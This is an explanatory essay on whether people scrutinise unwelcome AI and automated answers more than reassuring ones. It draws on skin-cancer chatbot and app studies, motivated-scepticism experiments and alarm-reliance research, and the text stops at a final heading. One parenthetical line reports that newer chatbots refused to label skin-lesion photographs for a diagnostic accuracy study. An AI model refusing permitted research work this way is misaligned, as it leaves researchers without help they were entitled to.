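# Good news, bad news and when people double-check an AI's answer

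## What counts as good news, bad news and a check?

People ask AI systems questions whose answers can be good or bad news for them, such as whether a mole is dangerous or a contract contains a harmful clause. Some of the answers are wrong, and the usual protection is for somebody to check them. Psychologists have long argued that people demand more evidence for an unwelcome conclusion than for a welcome one, a tendency they call motivated scepticism. Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which people took a saliva test for an invented enzyme deficiency. If people treat AI answers the same way, they will catch many of the false alarms but miss the false reassurances. Whether they do is still unsettled, because few studies have tested it directly and their results partly conflict.

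Suppose a woman and a man each photograph a mole and ask a chatbot about it. The chatbot tells her that hers looks harmless and tells him that his looks suspicious and he should see a doctor. Both answers are wrong. She has melanoma, which causes most skin-cancer deaths, and he has an ordinary mole. Within a few weeks, a dermatologist examines his mole, perhaps removes it, and tells him it was harmless. She has no appointment, so she won't learn of the mistake until the mole changes enough to worry her, and by then the cancer may have spread.

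This doesn't require any bias on her part, because an alarming answer tends to come with advice to get it checked, and a reassuring one with advice that no check is needed. Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, listed the advice that several apps gave with their results. SkinVision, an app on sale in Europe, told users with a high-risk result to see a doctor as soon as possible. It told users with a low-risk result that there was "not much to worry about" and that they should watch for changes. Mole Detective, since withdrawn, told low-risk users that they needed no consultation. So when people with bad news see a doctor more often than people with good news, some of the difference comes from people following the advice they were given. That part has to be subtracted before attributing the difference to motivated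 scepticism.

### The two-by-two table

An answer can be reassuring (an "all-clear") or alarming, and either kind can be right or wrong, which makes four outcomes. Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues (2026), in *From ABCD to AI*, gave three chatbot models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, the same 100 photographs of skin lesions. Laboratory examination of the tissue had shown half of the lesions to be malignant and half benign. The researchers made each model pick one label per photograph. Gemini 3's answers came out like this:

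| | Lesion is malignant | Lesion is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming answer | 24 correct alarms | 3 false alarms |
| Reassuring answer | 26 false reassurances | 47 correct all-clears |

Other names for a false reassurance are a miss and a false negative; a false alarm is a false positive.

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the tool flags, here 24 of 50, or 48%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it clears, here 47 of 50, or 94%. Calculating either one requires knowing which cases are real problems. A user has only the tool's answer, and the two predictive values measure how often that answer is right. The positive predictive value is the share of alarming answers that are right, here 24 of 27, or 89%. The negative predictive value is the share of reassuring answers that are right, here 47 of 73, or 64%, which means that more than a third of the lesions Gemini 3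 cleared were cancers.

That last figure is so bad mainly because half the photographs showed cancer. Predictive values depend on how common the problem is. If p is the share of moles that are malignant, then

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p].

If 100 of 10,000 moles were malignant (an invented rate, but more realistic than half) and Gemini 3 kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would catch 48 cancers and miss 52. It would also clear 9,306 harmless moles and raise a false alarm over 594. An alarm would then be right only 7.5% of the time, and an all-clear 99.4% of the time. Most of that 99.4% comes from the rarity of the disease, since 99% of the moles were already harmless. An all-clear would lower the risk that a mole is malignant from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 180.

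Suppose that everyone with an alarm sees a dermatologist and nobody with an all-clear does. The dermatologists find 594 mistakes, all false alarms. The 52 missed cancers go undetected until they cause symptoms. Anyone who judged the model by its known errors would conclude that it never misses a cancer and raises far too many false alarms. Statisticians call this partial verification bias. *Partial reference bias*, an entry in the online Catalog of Bias, gives the example of a study of PET scans for lung nodules in which only patients with a positive scan had a biopsy.

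False alarms outnumber misses by more than eleven to one in this example, and still every error that survives is a miss. So it isn't enough to ask which way a tool leans. Some chatbots have leaned towards alarm. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 Omni and ChatGPT-4 Turbo* found that those two older models often labelled harmless lesions as melanoma. A model like that makes fewer false reassurances to begin with, but uneven checking hides the ones it does make. (The Gemini 3 counts are better as arithmetic than as a guide to the chatbots of late 2026. When Andrei and colleagues tried several newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, these refused to label the photographs at all.)

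In practice, some people follow up after good news, and not everyone does after bad news. In 2019 a Dutch health insurer offered the skin-cancer app SkinVision free to 2.2 million adults. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, examined the insurance claims of 18,960 people who used it. Among users with at least one high-risk rating, who were roughly in the man's position, 9.9% had a claim that year for a mole or other benign growth, against 1.6% of similar people without the app. Among users with only low-risk ratings, the figure was 3.5%, against 1.7% of similar non-users. The difference was much larger for the high-risk group, as one would expect given the app's advice. The low-risk group probably also had more claims than non-users because people who download a skin-cancer app are already worried about their skin.

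In the same study, a panel of dermatologists reviewed the users' photographs and reversed 33.8% of the app's high-risk ratings and 2.8% of its low-risk ones. The app gave so many low-risk ratings that the 2.8% amounts to 1,277 photographs.

### Checking, accepting, rejecting and avoiding

A check is any attempt to get independent evidence about an answer before using it, such as opening a source, repeating a test or asking a second person. If the woman with the melanoma had shown her photograph to two more chatbots, she might have felt careful, but their answers might not have been independent. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both missed 20 of the 26 cancers that Gemini 3 missed. In those cases, she would have learned almost nothing from the two extra all-clears.

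The man with the suspicious-looking mole can check the answer by seeing a dermatologist. He can accept it, meaning that he acts on it, for instance by paying a clinic to remove the mole without asking further questions. These two responses overlap, because people can also accept an answer after checking it. He can reject it unchecked, on the grounds that chatbots too often tell people they have cancer. Or he can avoid it by closing the app and trying not to think about the mole.

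These responses have very different consequences. If motivated scepticism leads people to check bad news, they correct false alarms while false reassurances accumulate. If it leads them to dismiss bad news, they also reject accurate alarms, and no errors get corrected. Doubt is compatible with most of these responses, so a finding that people "doubt" unwelcome answers doesn't show which one is occurring.

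Researchers who study how people use AI advice have mostly measured how much people adopt it, rather than whether they check it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The "switch fraction" is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. The "weight of advice" is how far they move towards the AI's answer, so someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway. Neither measure distinguishes people who checked the AI's answer and found it was right from people who accepted it without checking.

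Ratings of trust are an even less direct measure of checking. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong, and criticized researchers for using measures of this ability interchangeably with measures of trust. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, mostly students, and found no detectable link between how much they trusted chatbots and how much they said they double-checked (a correlation of 0.01). Of those surveyed, 67% agreed that they double-check before acting, but these were self-reported answers to a single question, and nobody observed whether they did so.

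Agreement and checking can also depend on different things. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a warm conversational style made people agree more with a chatbot when it was wrong, but whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots. An experimenter who recorded only agreement could easily mistake the effect of warmth for a drop in checking.

### Wanted, expected and already believed

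The outcome valence of an answer is whether it is good or bad news for the person who receives it. Good news is usually reassuring and bad news is usually alarming, but not always. For example, "no sign of pregnancy" relieves some couples and disappoints others.

Valence is also easy to confuse with surprise. Most people expect to be healthy, so a bad test result is usually both unwelcome and unexpected, and either could make them doubt it. In *Biased Reasoning*, Renner separated the two at a cholesterol screening in Berlin. She asked 590 people what result they expected, gave them their real result, and had them rate the test's accuracy on a seven-point scale. Bad news lowered the ratings only when people had not expected it. Those people gave the test 5.2 on average, while the other three groups, including people who had expected their bad news, gave it between 5.8 and 6.0. At a second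 screening six months later, people even doubted good news if they had not expected it and it contradicted their first result. Renner suspects that earlier experiments on health news mixed up valence and expectation.

Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, reached a different conclusion by studying the 2016 US presidential election, when many of Donald Trump's supporters expected Hillary Clinton to win. They showed people polling results that favoured one candidate or the other. People changed their forecasts more when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, whoever they had expected to win. They did not change them more when the polls confirmed their existing forecast.

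These studies disagree less than they seem to. In both, the gap between responses to welcome and unwelcome news was wider among people whose expectations the news contradicted. When the news was expected, the gap remained in the election study but nearly disappeared in the cholesterol study. Neither study recorded whether people checked the news. Renner measured how accurate people rated it, and Tappin and colleagues measured how far people moved a slider.

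Neither study needed to distinguish what people expect an answer to be from what they think is true, but with chatbots the two can easily differ. A man may be sure that his mole is harmless and still expect a chatbot to send him to a doctor, because he thinks chatbots always do. The advice to see a doctor is then unwelcome and contradicts his opinion, but it doesn't surprise him. If he ignores it, an experimenter who asked only what he expected the chatbot to say would misread the reason.

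### The affected person and the reviewer

The woman with the mole has her own life at stake. A radiologist who reads an AI's verdict on a stranger's scan does not, and has no obvious reason to hope the verdict is wrong. But the radiologist has other reasons to treat the two answers differently, because an alarm creates more work and an all-clear lets the next case begin. If the patient and the radiologist both accept a false all-clear, the causes may have little in common, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

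In a small Dutch pilot, *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023) recruited 50 patients who had contacted their general practitioner about a skin lesion and had them try the SkinVision app before the visit. Of the 28 patients whose lesion was benign and whose rating was low-risk, 15 said they would be reassured and cancel. These are stated intentions, and SkinVision's maker paid for the study. The app wrongly reassured one patient, who said they would have gone to the doctor anyway, but one patient is too few to draw a conclusion from.

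The doctors examined each patient before seeing the app's rating. They never changed a diagnosis because of the rating, but they changed the treatment plan five times. Four of those changes followed high-risk ratings. One was a referral that found a premalignant growth, and another was an excision that turned out to be unnecessary. The fifth change followed an all-clear. The doctor already thought the lesion was harmless but had planned to refer the patient to a dermatologist. After the all-clear matched that view, the doctor booked a follow-up appointment instead, which replaced an independent check. The lesion was benign.

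Research on professionals uses its own terms for this. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated hiring advice, quotes an earlier definition that covers both overlooking a problem the aid missed and obeying the aid when it is wrong. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its error rate warrants. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found it where operators had other tasks competing for their attention. Alarm research, such as *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), divides the response to a warning system into compliance, acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, taking no action while it is silent. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias in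 medicine is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

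## Do people examine unwelcome results harder than welcome ones?

The best-known evidence on how people treat results about themselves comes from *Motivated Skepticism*, a 1992 paper in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez reported three experiments. In two of them, they told participants that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Ditto and Lopez told some participants that green meant they had the deficiency and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

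People hoping for a green result stared at the test strip much longer before accepting the result, according to a summary by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez also found that people with the bad result were more likely to repeat the test, named more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected it, and rated it as less accurate.

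Waiting and retesting are checks, because a slow strip might still change color and a second strip might give a different result. The list of irregularities and the accuracy rating only record people's opinions of the test. These old experiments still matter partly because many later studies collected only opinions.

The people who got good news also had a reason to keep watching. If the strips had been real but slow to change colour, anyone hoping for no change who stopped watching early would have been falsely reassured.

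In the remaining experiment, which did not concern health, people judged a student's intelligence from damning information that they uncovered one card at a time. They could stop as soon as they had reached a firm conclusion. By Gilbert's account, people who liked the student turned over card after card, looking for something nice to say, while those who disliked the student stopped after a few.

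Ditto and Lopez explained both results by a difference in standards. People need less evidence to accept a welcome conclusion, so they stop looking sooner. This difference alone could make someone wrong more often about the welcome conclusions she accepts than the unwelcome ones, even if she reads every piece of evidence fairly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she starts at even odds and that each supporting piece of evidence is twice as likely to turn up if the conclusion is true as if it is false. If she accepts a welcome conclusion at odds of 4 to 1, two supporting pieces can be enough, and she will be wrong one time in five. If she holds out for 32 to 1 on an unwelcome conclusion, she needs at least five pieces and will be wrong one time in 33.

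FORRT's *Studies published in the 1990s*, a catalogue of findings from that decade and attempts to repeat them, had no entry for the saliva experiments in November 2026. It covers only 182 studies, so someone may well have repeated the experiments anyway.

### Choosing the right check

Spending longer on a result doesn't help much if people check the wrong evidence. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), tested whether an unwelcome claim also makes people better at choosing what to check. They used a puzzle in which people see one side of each of four cards and must pick the ones that could prove a rule false. Only about 20% of people usually solve it, because most pick a card that could fit the rule and overlook one that could break it.

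The researchers first gave 44 students a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were. It sorted nearly everyone clearly into "high" or "low" emotional lability. The students then read that scientists suspected a link between one of these types and early death. They had to test the rule that everyone of that type in a sample of monks and rabbis had died early. Each of the four cards stood for one of these men, and the visible sides read "low emotional lability", "high emotional lability", "early death" and "late death".

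A student testing whether low emotional lability always means early death should turn over the "low emotional lability" card, in case that man died late, and the "late death" card, in case that man had low lability. The "early death" card is tempting but can't disprove the rule, because under the rule, men of either type can die early.

When the rule threatened students of their own type, 11 of 24 chose the right pair, compared with 2 of 20 when it threatened the other type. Random guessing would have succeeded one time in six, so the unthreatened students did slightly worse than chance. The gap is uncertain because there were so few students, and a rough 95% interval runs from 12 to 60 percentage points. A second experiment, in which the rule implied that a threatening stereotype was true, also found a large advantage for the threatened group.

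Nearly everyone picked the card that named the type in question, so the difference came from the "late death" card. Wanting the rule to be false seems to have led students to look for the man who would break it. Dawson and colleagues cite earlier work in which paying people for correct answers barely helped, so a general wish to be right doesn't have this effect. If unwelcome AI answers have the same effect, people would check them more and better.

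The researchers describe people as asking "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. People can usually answer yes to the first question, because some evidence supports almost any claim, and no to the second, because almost any body of evidence has a flaw.

Kunda (1990) argued in *The case for motivated reasoning* that people reach the conclusions they want only if they can build a justification that seems reasonable, even if it isn't sound. In *Sickle cell disease screening*, an interview study of parents whose newborns had tested positive at a hospital in Ghana, one woman said that her husband still rejected the result because he often gave blood at that hospital and thought it would have turned him away if he had the disease. But healthy parents can carry the gene and pass it on. He had examined the result, in a way, and had found an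 argument against it without collecting any evidence about his child.

### Surprise as a rival explanation

Most people expect to be healthy. In the saliva experiments, people who expected good health would have expected the strip to turn green if green meant "healthy" and to stay plain if green meant "ill". For them, the bad result was also the surprising one. They may have waited longer and tested again because the test seemed to have gone wrong, regardless of what they hoped it would show.

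Some psychologists defend this kind of doubt as good reasoning because it follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose 10,000 people take a saliva test, 1 in 100 of them has the deficiency, and 5% of the strips are duds that give either result at random, while the rest are always right. The 500 duds produce 250 bad results and 250 good ones. The 9,500 working strips produce 95 bad results and 9,405 good ones. A person with a bad result should then think it 72% likely that the strip was a dud (250 of 345), compared with 2.6% for a person with a good result (250 of 9,655). Even someone who didn't care about the outcome would rate the test as less accurate after a bad result and would have more reason to repeat it.

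The same arithmetic shows how to separate surprise from desire. If half of the people had the deficiency, good and bad results would each have a 5% chance of having come from a dud, so surprise could not explain any extra doubt about the bad result. If 90% had it, the good result would deserve more doubt, because it would have a 21% chance of having come from a dud.

Renner's cholesterol screening came close to this test because she knew what each person had expected, and her results mostly support surprise as the explanation. The election study by Tappin and colleagues supports desire instead, but its participants were forecasting a public event and had no test they could suspect of being faulty. Renner's evidence is closer to the situation of someone given a medical answer, though nobody knows whether the people who doubted their results would also have been the ones to retest.

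Interviews with patients also show that surprise can make people doubt both good and bad results. *That same stigma...that same hatred and negativity* reports interviews with people with HIV about their experiences of COVID-19. Of the 21 who had taken a COVID test, one who tested positive and one who tested negative disbelieved the result because it clashed with how they felt. The man who tested negative thought the test was wrong because he had felt hot and had recognized the symptoms people described. Some of the Ghanaian parents also said they had disbelieved their baby's result because they weren't expecting it, while others who knew of the disease in their family were not surprised. Patients' own explanations are weak evidence about causes, though, because a parent who says "I wasn't expecting it" may also have strongly hoped that the result was false.

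Psychologists have often treated the two explanations, prior beliefs and preferences, as one. Edwards and Smith (1996) studied how people scrutinize arguments that conflict with their prior beliefs. They listed Ditto and Lopez among others who had proposed that people scrutinize such arguments more, although Ditto and Lopez's paper was about preferences.

Surprise is a weaker explanation for the card experiment than for the saliva test. Each rule threatened some students and was harmless to others, so the content of the claim can't account for the result. Still, most students presumably expected a long life, so a claim that their own type dies early would contradict their expectations as well as their wishes.

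The Bayesian defence can explain why people are hard on strong evidence against what they believe, but Jettinghoff (2025) argued in *Believe What You Will*, a doctoral thesis in psychology, that it can't explain why they so readily accept weak evidence in favour. In four studies, people were more willing to count an anecdote, or the opinion of a single non-expert, as evidence when it supported a conclusion they preferred.

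This objection is a good one, but it doesn't fully defeat the defence. In the example with the dud strips, a good result lowers the chance of a dud from 5% to 2.6%. So people have some reason to think better of a source that agrees with what they already believe. But a prior belief can't turn an anecdote into a different kind of information, and Jettinghoff's participants seem to have been closer to treating it as if it could. However, the studies recorded what people classed as evidence, not whether they looked for more.

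Jettinghoff also asked people whether they approved of letting social, emotional or moral goals influence their factual beliefs, and many did. Only those who approved of social and emotional bias showed signs of a self-serving bias. Psychologists have usually assumed that people have to hide this kind of reasoning from themselves. If some people see nothing wrong with it, telling them that they are examining good news less closely may not change much. In two further experiments, though, even people who valued unbiased reasoning treated anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral reason to.

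### The dispute over belief updating

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality*, asked people to estimate their own chances of suffering misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery, told them the average risk, and then asked for a second estimate. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. If that is right, bad news has less effect on people even when they have no chance to check it.

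Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) replied in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* that the pattern was a statistical artefact. One problem is how experimenters decide which news is good. Suppose a woman thinks that 30% of people get a certain illness, but puts her own risk at 20% because nobody in her family has had it. The experimenter tells her that the average is 25%, and records this as bad news because it is above her estimate for herself. But it is below what she thought the average was, so she sensibly lowers her own estimate, and in the data she appears to ignore bad news.

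Shah and colleagues showed with simulations that unbiased reasoners could produce the apparent bias, and they found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments. Garrett and Sharot responded in 2017 with further tests in which the bias still appeared.

Economists have tried to avoid the problem by giving people signals whose accuracy is known, so that Bayes' rule can be used to calculate exactly how much each person should change their belief. Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, did this with questions that touched on people's egos, questions that affected their earnings, and questions where the answer made no difference to them. People departed from Bayes' rule in a similarly lopsided way on all three, so wanting a particular answer is a poor explanation for the pattern.

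The evidence for biased updating is weaker than the evidence for biased checking. A person may also check in a biased way while updating correctly, by adjusting his confidence the right amount after both good and bad results but retesting only after the bad ones. Experiments on updating would miss this bias, because they give everyone the same information and don't let them decide when to stop looking.

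People also don't always search in a way that favours what they want. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013) reports three studies of consumers who had a preference but had not yet chosen. They showed no tendency to look for information that supported the preferred product, whether it was cheap or expensive, or meant for pleasure or practical use. This finding and Ditto and Lopez's can both be true, because these studies examined which information people looked for, while Ditto and Lopez measured how long people kept looking.

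### Looking away

Bad news sometimes makes people look less. *The Ostrich Effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) found that Scandinavian and American investors looked at their accounts more often in rising markets than in flat or falling ones. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) found, from daily records, that online logins fell by 9.5% after market declines. Both studies tracked real behaviour with real savings at stake, and their results are the opposite of the saliva test's.

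Students in a stock-picking game reported seeing news about the stocks more often after they had lost than after they had won. In *The Effect of Prior Beliefs and Outcomes on Information Processing* (Ko, Hansch and colleagues, 2007), 154 finance students played once a week for up to six weeks. Each week they received $10, which they could keep or bet. One bet, which paid double or nothing, was on which of two similar stocks would do better over the following week. The students also said whether they had seen any news about each stock, and whether it was good, bad or neutral.

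The extra attention didn't make the students more critical of their choice. On average, they reported finding better news about their chosen stock after it lost than after it won, and they were also more likely to bet on it again after a loss. The students reported their own reading, so part of the difference in news may come from what they remembered or chose to mention. Betting again on a loser could also reflect a belief that its luck was due to turn. Even so, the game gives reason not to assume that people who examine bad news more closely end up with fewer errors, since these students seem to have come away with reasons to keep their original opinion.

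No experiment described here varied the likely causes of people checking bad news or avoiding it one at a time, so the explanation has to come from comparing situations that differ in many ways. One likely cause is whether checking could overturn the bad news. A second saliva strip might turn green, but an investor who knows that the market has fallen will almost certainly find that his own savings have fallen too, so logging in is unpleasant and unlikely to cheer him up.

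Another difference is whether people have a decision to make soon. The students in the stock game had to place another bet within days, and news might help them with it. Many people saving for retirement have nothing to decide this week. Kunda distinguishes wanting to be accurate from wanting to reach a particular conclusion. People who want to be accurate put more effort into a problem and look more carefully at the relevant information. A decision that depends on the answer gives people a good reason to want accuracy. But wanting accuracy can't fully explain the saliva results, because people who cared only about accuracy would also have worried about a false all-clear for a dangerous deficiency.

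A person can have an unwelcome result checked and then become less willing to be tested again. *Psychological and Behavioral Impact of Participation in Ovarian Cancer Screening* compares 375 women whose routine ultrasound scan had raised a false alarm with 375 similar women whose scan was normal. The women with the false alarm needed a repeat scan to find out what the abnormality was, so their bad news was checked almost by default. They were more distressed about ovarian cancer than the other women, and still were four months later. They also saw fewer benefits in screening, and after one month they had weaker intentions about future screening. These results cover intentions, not actual attendance, but if the women acted on them, any cancer they developed later would be less likely to be found by screening.

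## What do alarm and monitoring studies show about trusting an all-clear?

Students who watch a control panel in a laboratory have much less at stake than the people who took the saliva test, because responding to a warning usually takes only a key press. They still treat alarms and all-clears differently. In most of these experiments, the automated aid reports a problem when it detects one, and its silence serves as the all-clear.

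Researchers distinguish two errors people make with such aids. In an omission error, someone accepts a false reassurance, missing a problem because the aid didn't report it. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong prompt, usually a false alarm, without checking other evidence or despite evidence that contradicts it.

### Missed gauges in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing the same monitoring job with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, and pressed buttons when they passed a point on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and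 gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

On average, students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although a look at the gauges or map would have exposed the mistake. Nobody recorded where they looked, so this is indirect evidence about checking. But both groups faced the same six events, so the aid very likely caused the extra misses.

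The aid was still worth having. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

The students underestimated the aid, so overconfidence in it doesn't explain their misses well. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44). Pilots have shown a similar gap between what they say and what they do. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

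The students accepted wrong prompts more often than wrong silences, so these results don't show that people check alarms more than silence. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, though, because the researchers counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing an unannounced event.

Skitka's team then tried to reduce both errors, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. They detected no change in either error from adding a second person, telling people that they must verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Teaching people about the two errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it had no detectable effect on the number of events they missed. The "Verify" label was unlikely to help people notice those events, because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction.

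### Why trust in alarms and trust in silence should be separate

The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (not acting when the alarm is silent). He argued that a sensible operator would base each on different information.

Suppose that leaving a real problem alone costs M and acting when nothing is wrong costs F. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real problem is the positive predictive value (PPV). Acting is the cheaper choice on average if

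PPV × M > (1 − PPV) × F, which means PPV > F / (F + M).

When the alarm is silent, the chance that all is well is the negative predictive value (NPV). Doing nothing is cheaper on average if

NPV × F > (1 − NPV) × M, which means NPV > M / (F + M).

If missing a problem is nine times as bad as acting needlessly, the operator should act on alarms when more than 10% of them are right, and do nothing during silence when more than 90% of silences are right. The rule for alarms depends only on the PPV and the rule for silence only on the NPV. Wiczorek and colleagues, describing Meyer's analysis, therefore say that trust in one should be independent of trust in the other.

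This holds only if the operator knows both values. Someone with a new smoke detector doesn't, so if it goes off for no reason, she may fairly suspect that it is broken and would also stay silent in a fire. But she could just as reasonably trust its silence more, because the detector may have been designed to go off at a lower level of smoke, which causes more false alarms but fewer missed fires.

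### False alarms and trust in silence

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley report an experiment, published in a journal the next year, that tested whether people keep the two kinds of trust separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge, and had to press a key if the gauge left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read, so checking it took attention away from the joystick.

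One group had no aid. The other three had a voice alert, which behaved as follows over 80 trials:

| Aid | Failures reported | Failures missed | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 |

When the aid was prone to false alarms, only 56% of its alarms were correct, but it was always correct when it stayed silent. When it was prone to misses, the two rates were swapped. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

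By Meyer's rule, the students with frequent false alarms should have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded, but they apparently didn't. In the seconds before any alarm or failure, their average tracking error was 243, roughly double that of students with a perfect aid or no aid. Students whose aid tended to miss failures also tracked badly, averaging 182, but they had good reason to watch the gauge during silence. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had lowered reliance as well as compliance. They inferred this from the joystick tracking errors, since they didn't record where anyone looked.

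Misses had a narrower effect. When a true alarm sounded, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students whose aid often gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds. Researchers call this loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect.

Dixon and colleagues offered three explanations for why false alarms also reduced trust in silence. The first is that the extra alarms kept interrupting the joystick task. The second is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people conclude that the aid is bad in general, without distinguishing between the two kinds of error. An operator who hears an alarm and finds nothing wrong knows at once that the aid has failed, but may never discover a miss. The third is that students watched the gauge during silence so that they could judge the next alarm quickly,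 though their slow responses count against this.

In this experiment, people were good at catching false reassurances. Students accepted the miss-prone aid's silence during only 5% of the failures it missed, but accepted 35% of false alarms. Skitka's students, by contrast, missed 41% of the events their aid didn't announce. The difference is probably partly due to how often the aids failed. Dixon's aid missed four failures in five, and students knew it would miss some, while Skitka's missed six events in 100. Dixon's students also had only one gauge to watch and at least 18 seconds to notice each failure.

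### Eye movements and later tests

An earlier experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), came closer to recording checks. It tracked the eyes of student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searching the ground for targets while watching for system failures. During quiet periods, pilots without an aid spent 13% of their viewing time on the system gauges. The share was 6% with a perfect aid, 19% with one that missed three failures in ten, and 11% with one that gave three false alarms and missed one failure. So false alarms seem to have undone most of the reduction in gauge-watching that a perfect aid produced.

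False alarms also delayed checking when the pilots were busy. Pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert from the aid with frequent false alarms, compared with 4 seconds after one from the miss-prone aid. With frequent false alarms, they detected only 42% of failures during busy periods, while pilots with no aid detected 92%. These percentages are rough because each pilot faced only ten failures.

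Designers may still have reason to accept some false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a system that warned of collisions with other aircraft. In one experiment, it produced 10 false alarms and 10 misses per condition. In the next, a lower alarm threshold produced 16 false alarms and 4 misses, which raised the share of silences that were correct from 71% to 82%. Pilots responded less readily to alarms from the more sensitive system, but they judged conflicts more accurately and flew better. They seem to have benefited from being able to rely more on the system's silence, as Meyer's rule would predict, though the two experiments used different pilots.

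At least half of the events in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments were real conflicts. As with the moles, a larger share of alarms is false when real problems are rarer. In some air traffic control systems, more than half of the alarms may be false.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Günzler tested whether the crossover between false alarms and trust in silence occurred only with aids that made one kind of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures. Before each picture, they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". The green cue is an explicit all-clear, which makes this experiment more relevant to AI answers than the others.

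In two groups of students, green cues were right 90% of the time, but red cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Students with the more accurate red cues were less inclined to report a threat after a green cue than with no cue, while the other group made no detectable use of green cues. Making green cues less accurate had no detectable effect on how students responded to red ones. Each group had only about 15 students, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

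False alarms being easier to notice can't easily explain these results, because the students saw a cue on every trial and learned afterwards whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, and so stop using all-clears whenever they lose confidence in an aid. They cite an earlier experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses made people rely much less on the absence of an alarm. But the students would have scored better if they had followed the cues every time.

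In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 people monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. The researchers made false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Both lowered trust ratings about equally, but false alarms mainly lowered compliance and misses mainly lowered reliance. This supports Meyer's distinction but doesn't rule out a smaller effect of false alarms on trust in the aid's silence.

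In the same experiment, changes in trust helped to explain how errors affected people's responses to alarms, but not their responses to silence, according to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a set of slides by one of the researchers. A researcher who relied only on trust questionnaires could therefore misjudge how people treat an all-clear. Yamani also calls the error rates in these experiments, around 30%, unrealistically high.

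If false alarms make people trust an alarm's silence less, a chatbot that often warns about harmless moles might lead its users to check its all-clears too. But the students in Dixon's and Wiczorek's experiments found out after every trial whether they were right. Chatbot users mostly learn only of the false alarms, so they might instead decide that the chatbot warns too readily, which would make its all-clears seem especially safe.

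### Why silence is hard to monitor

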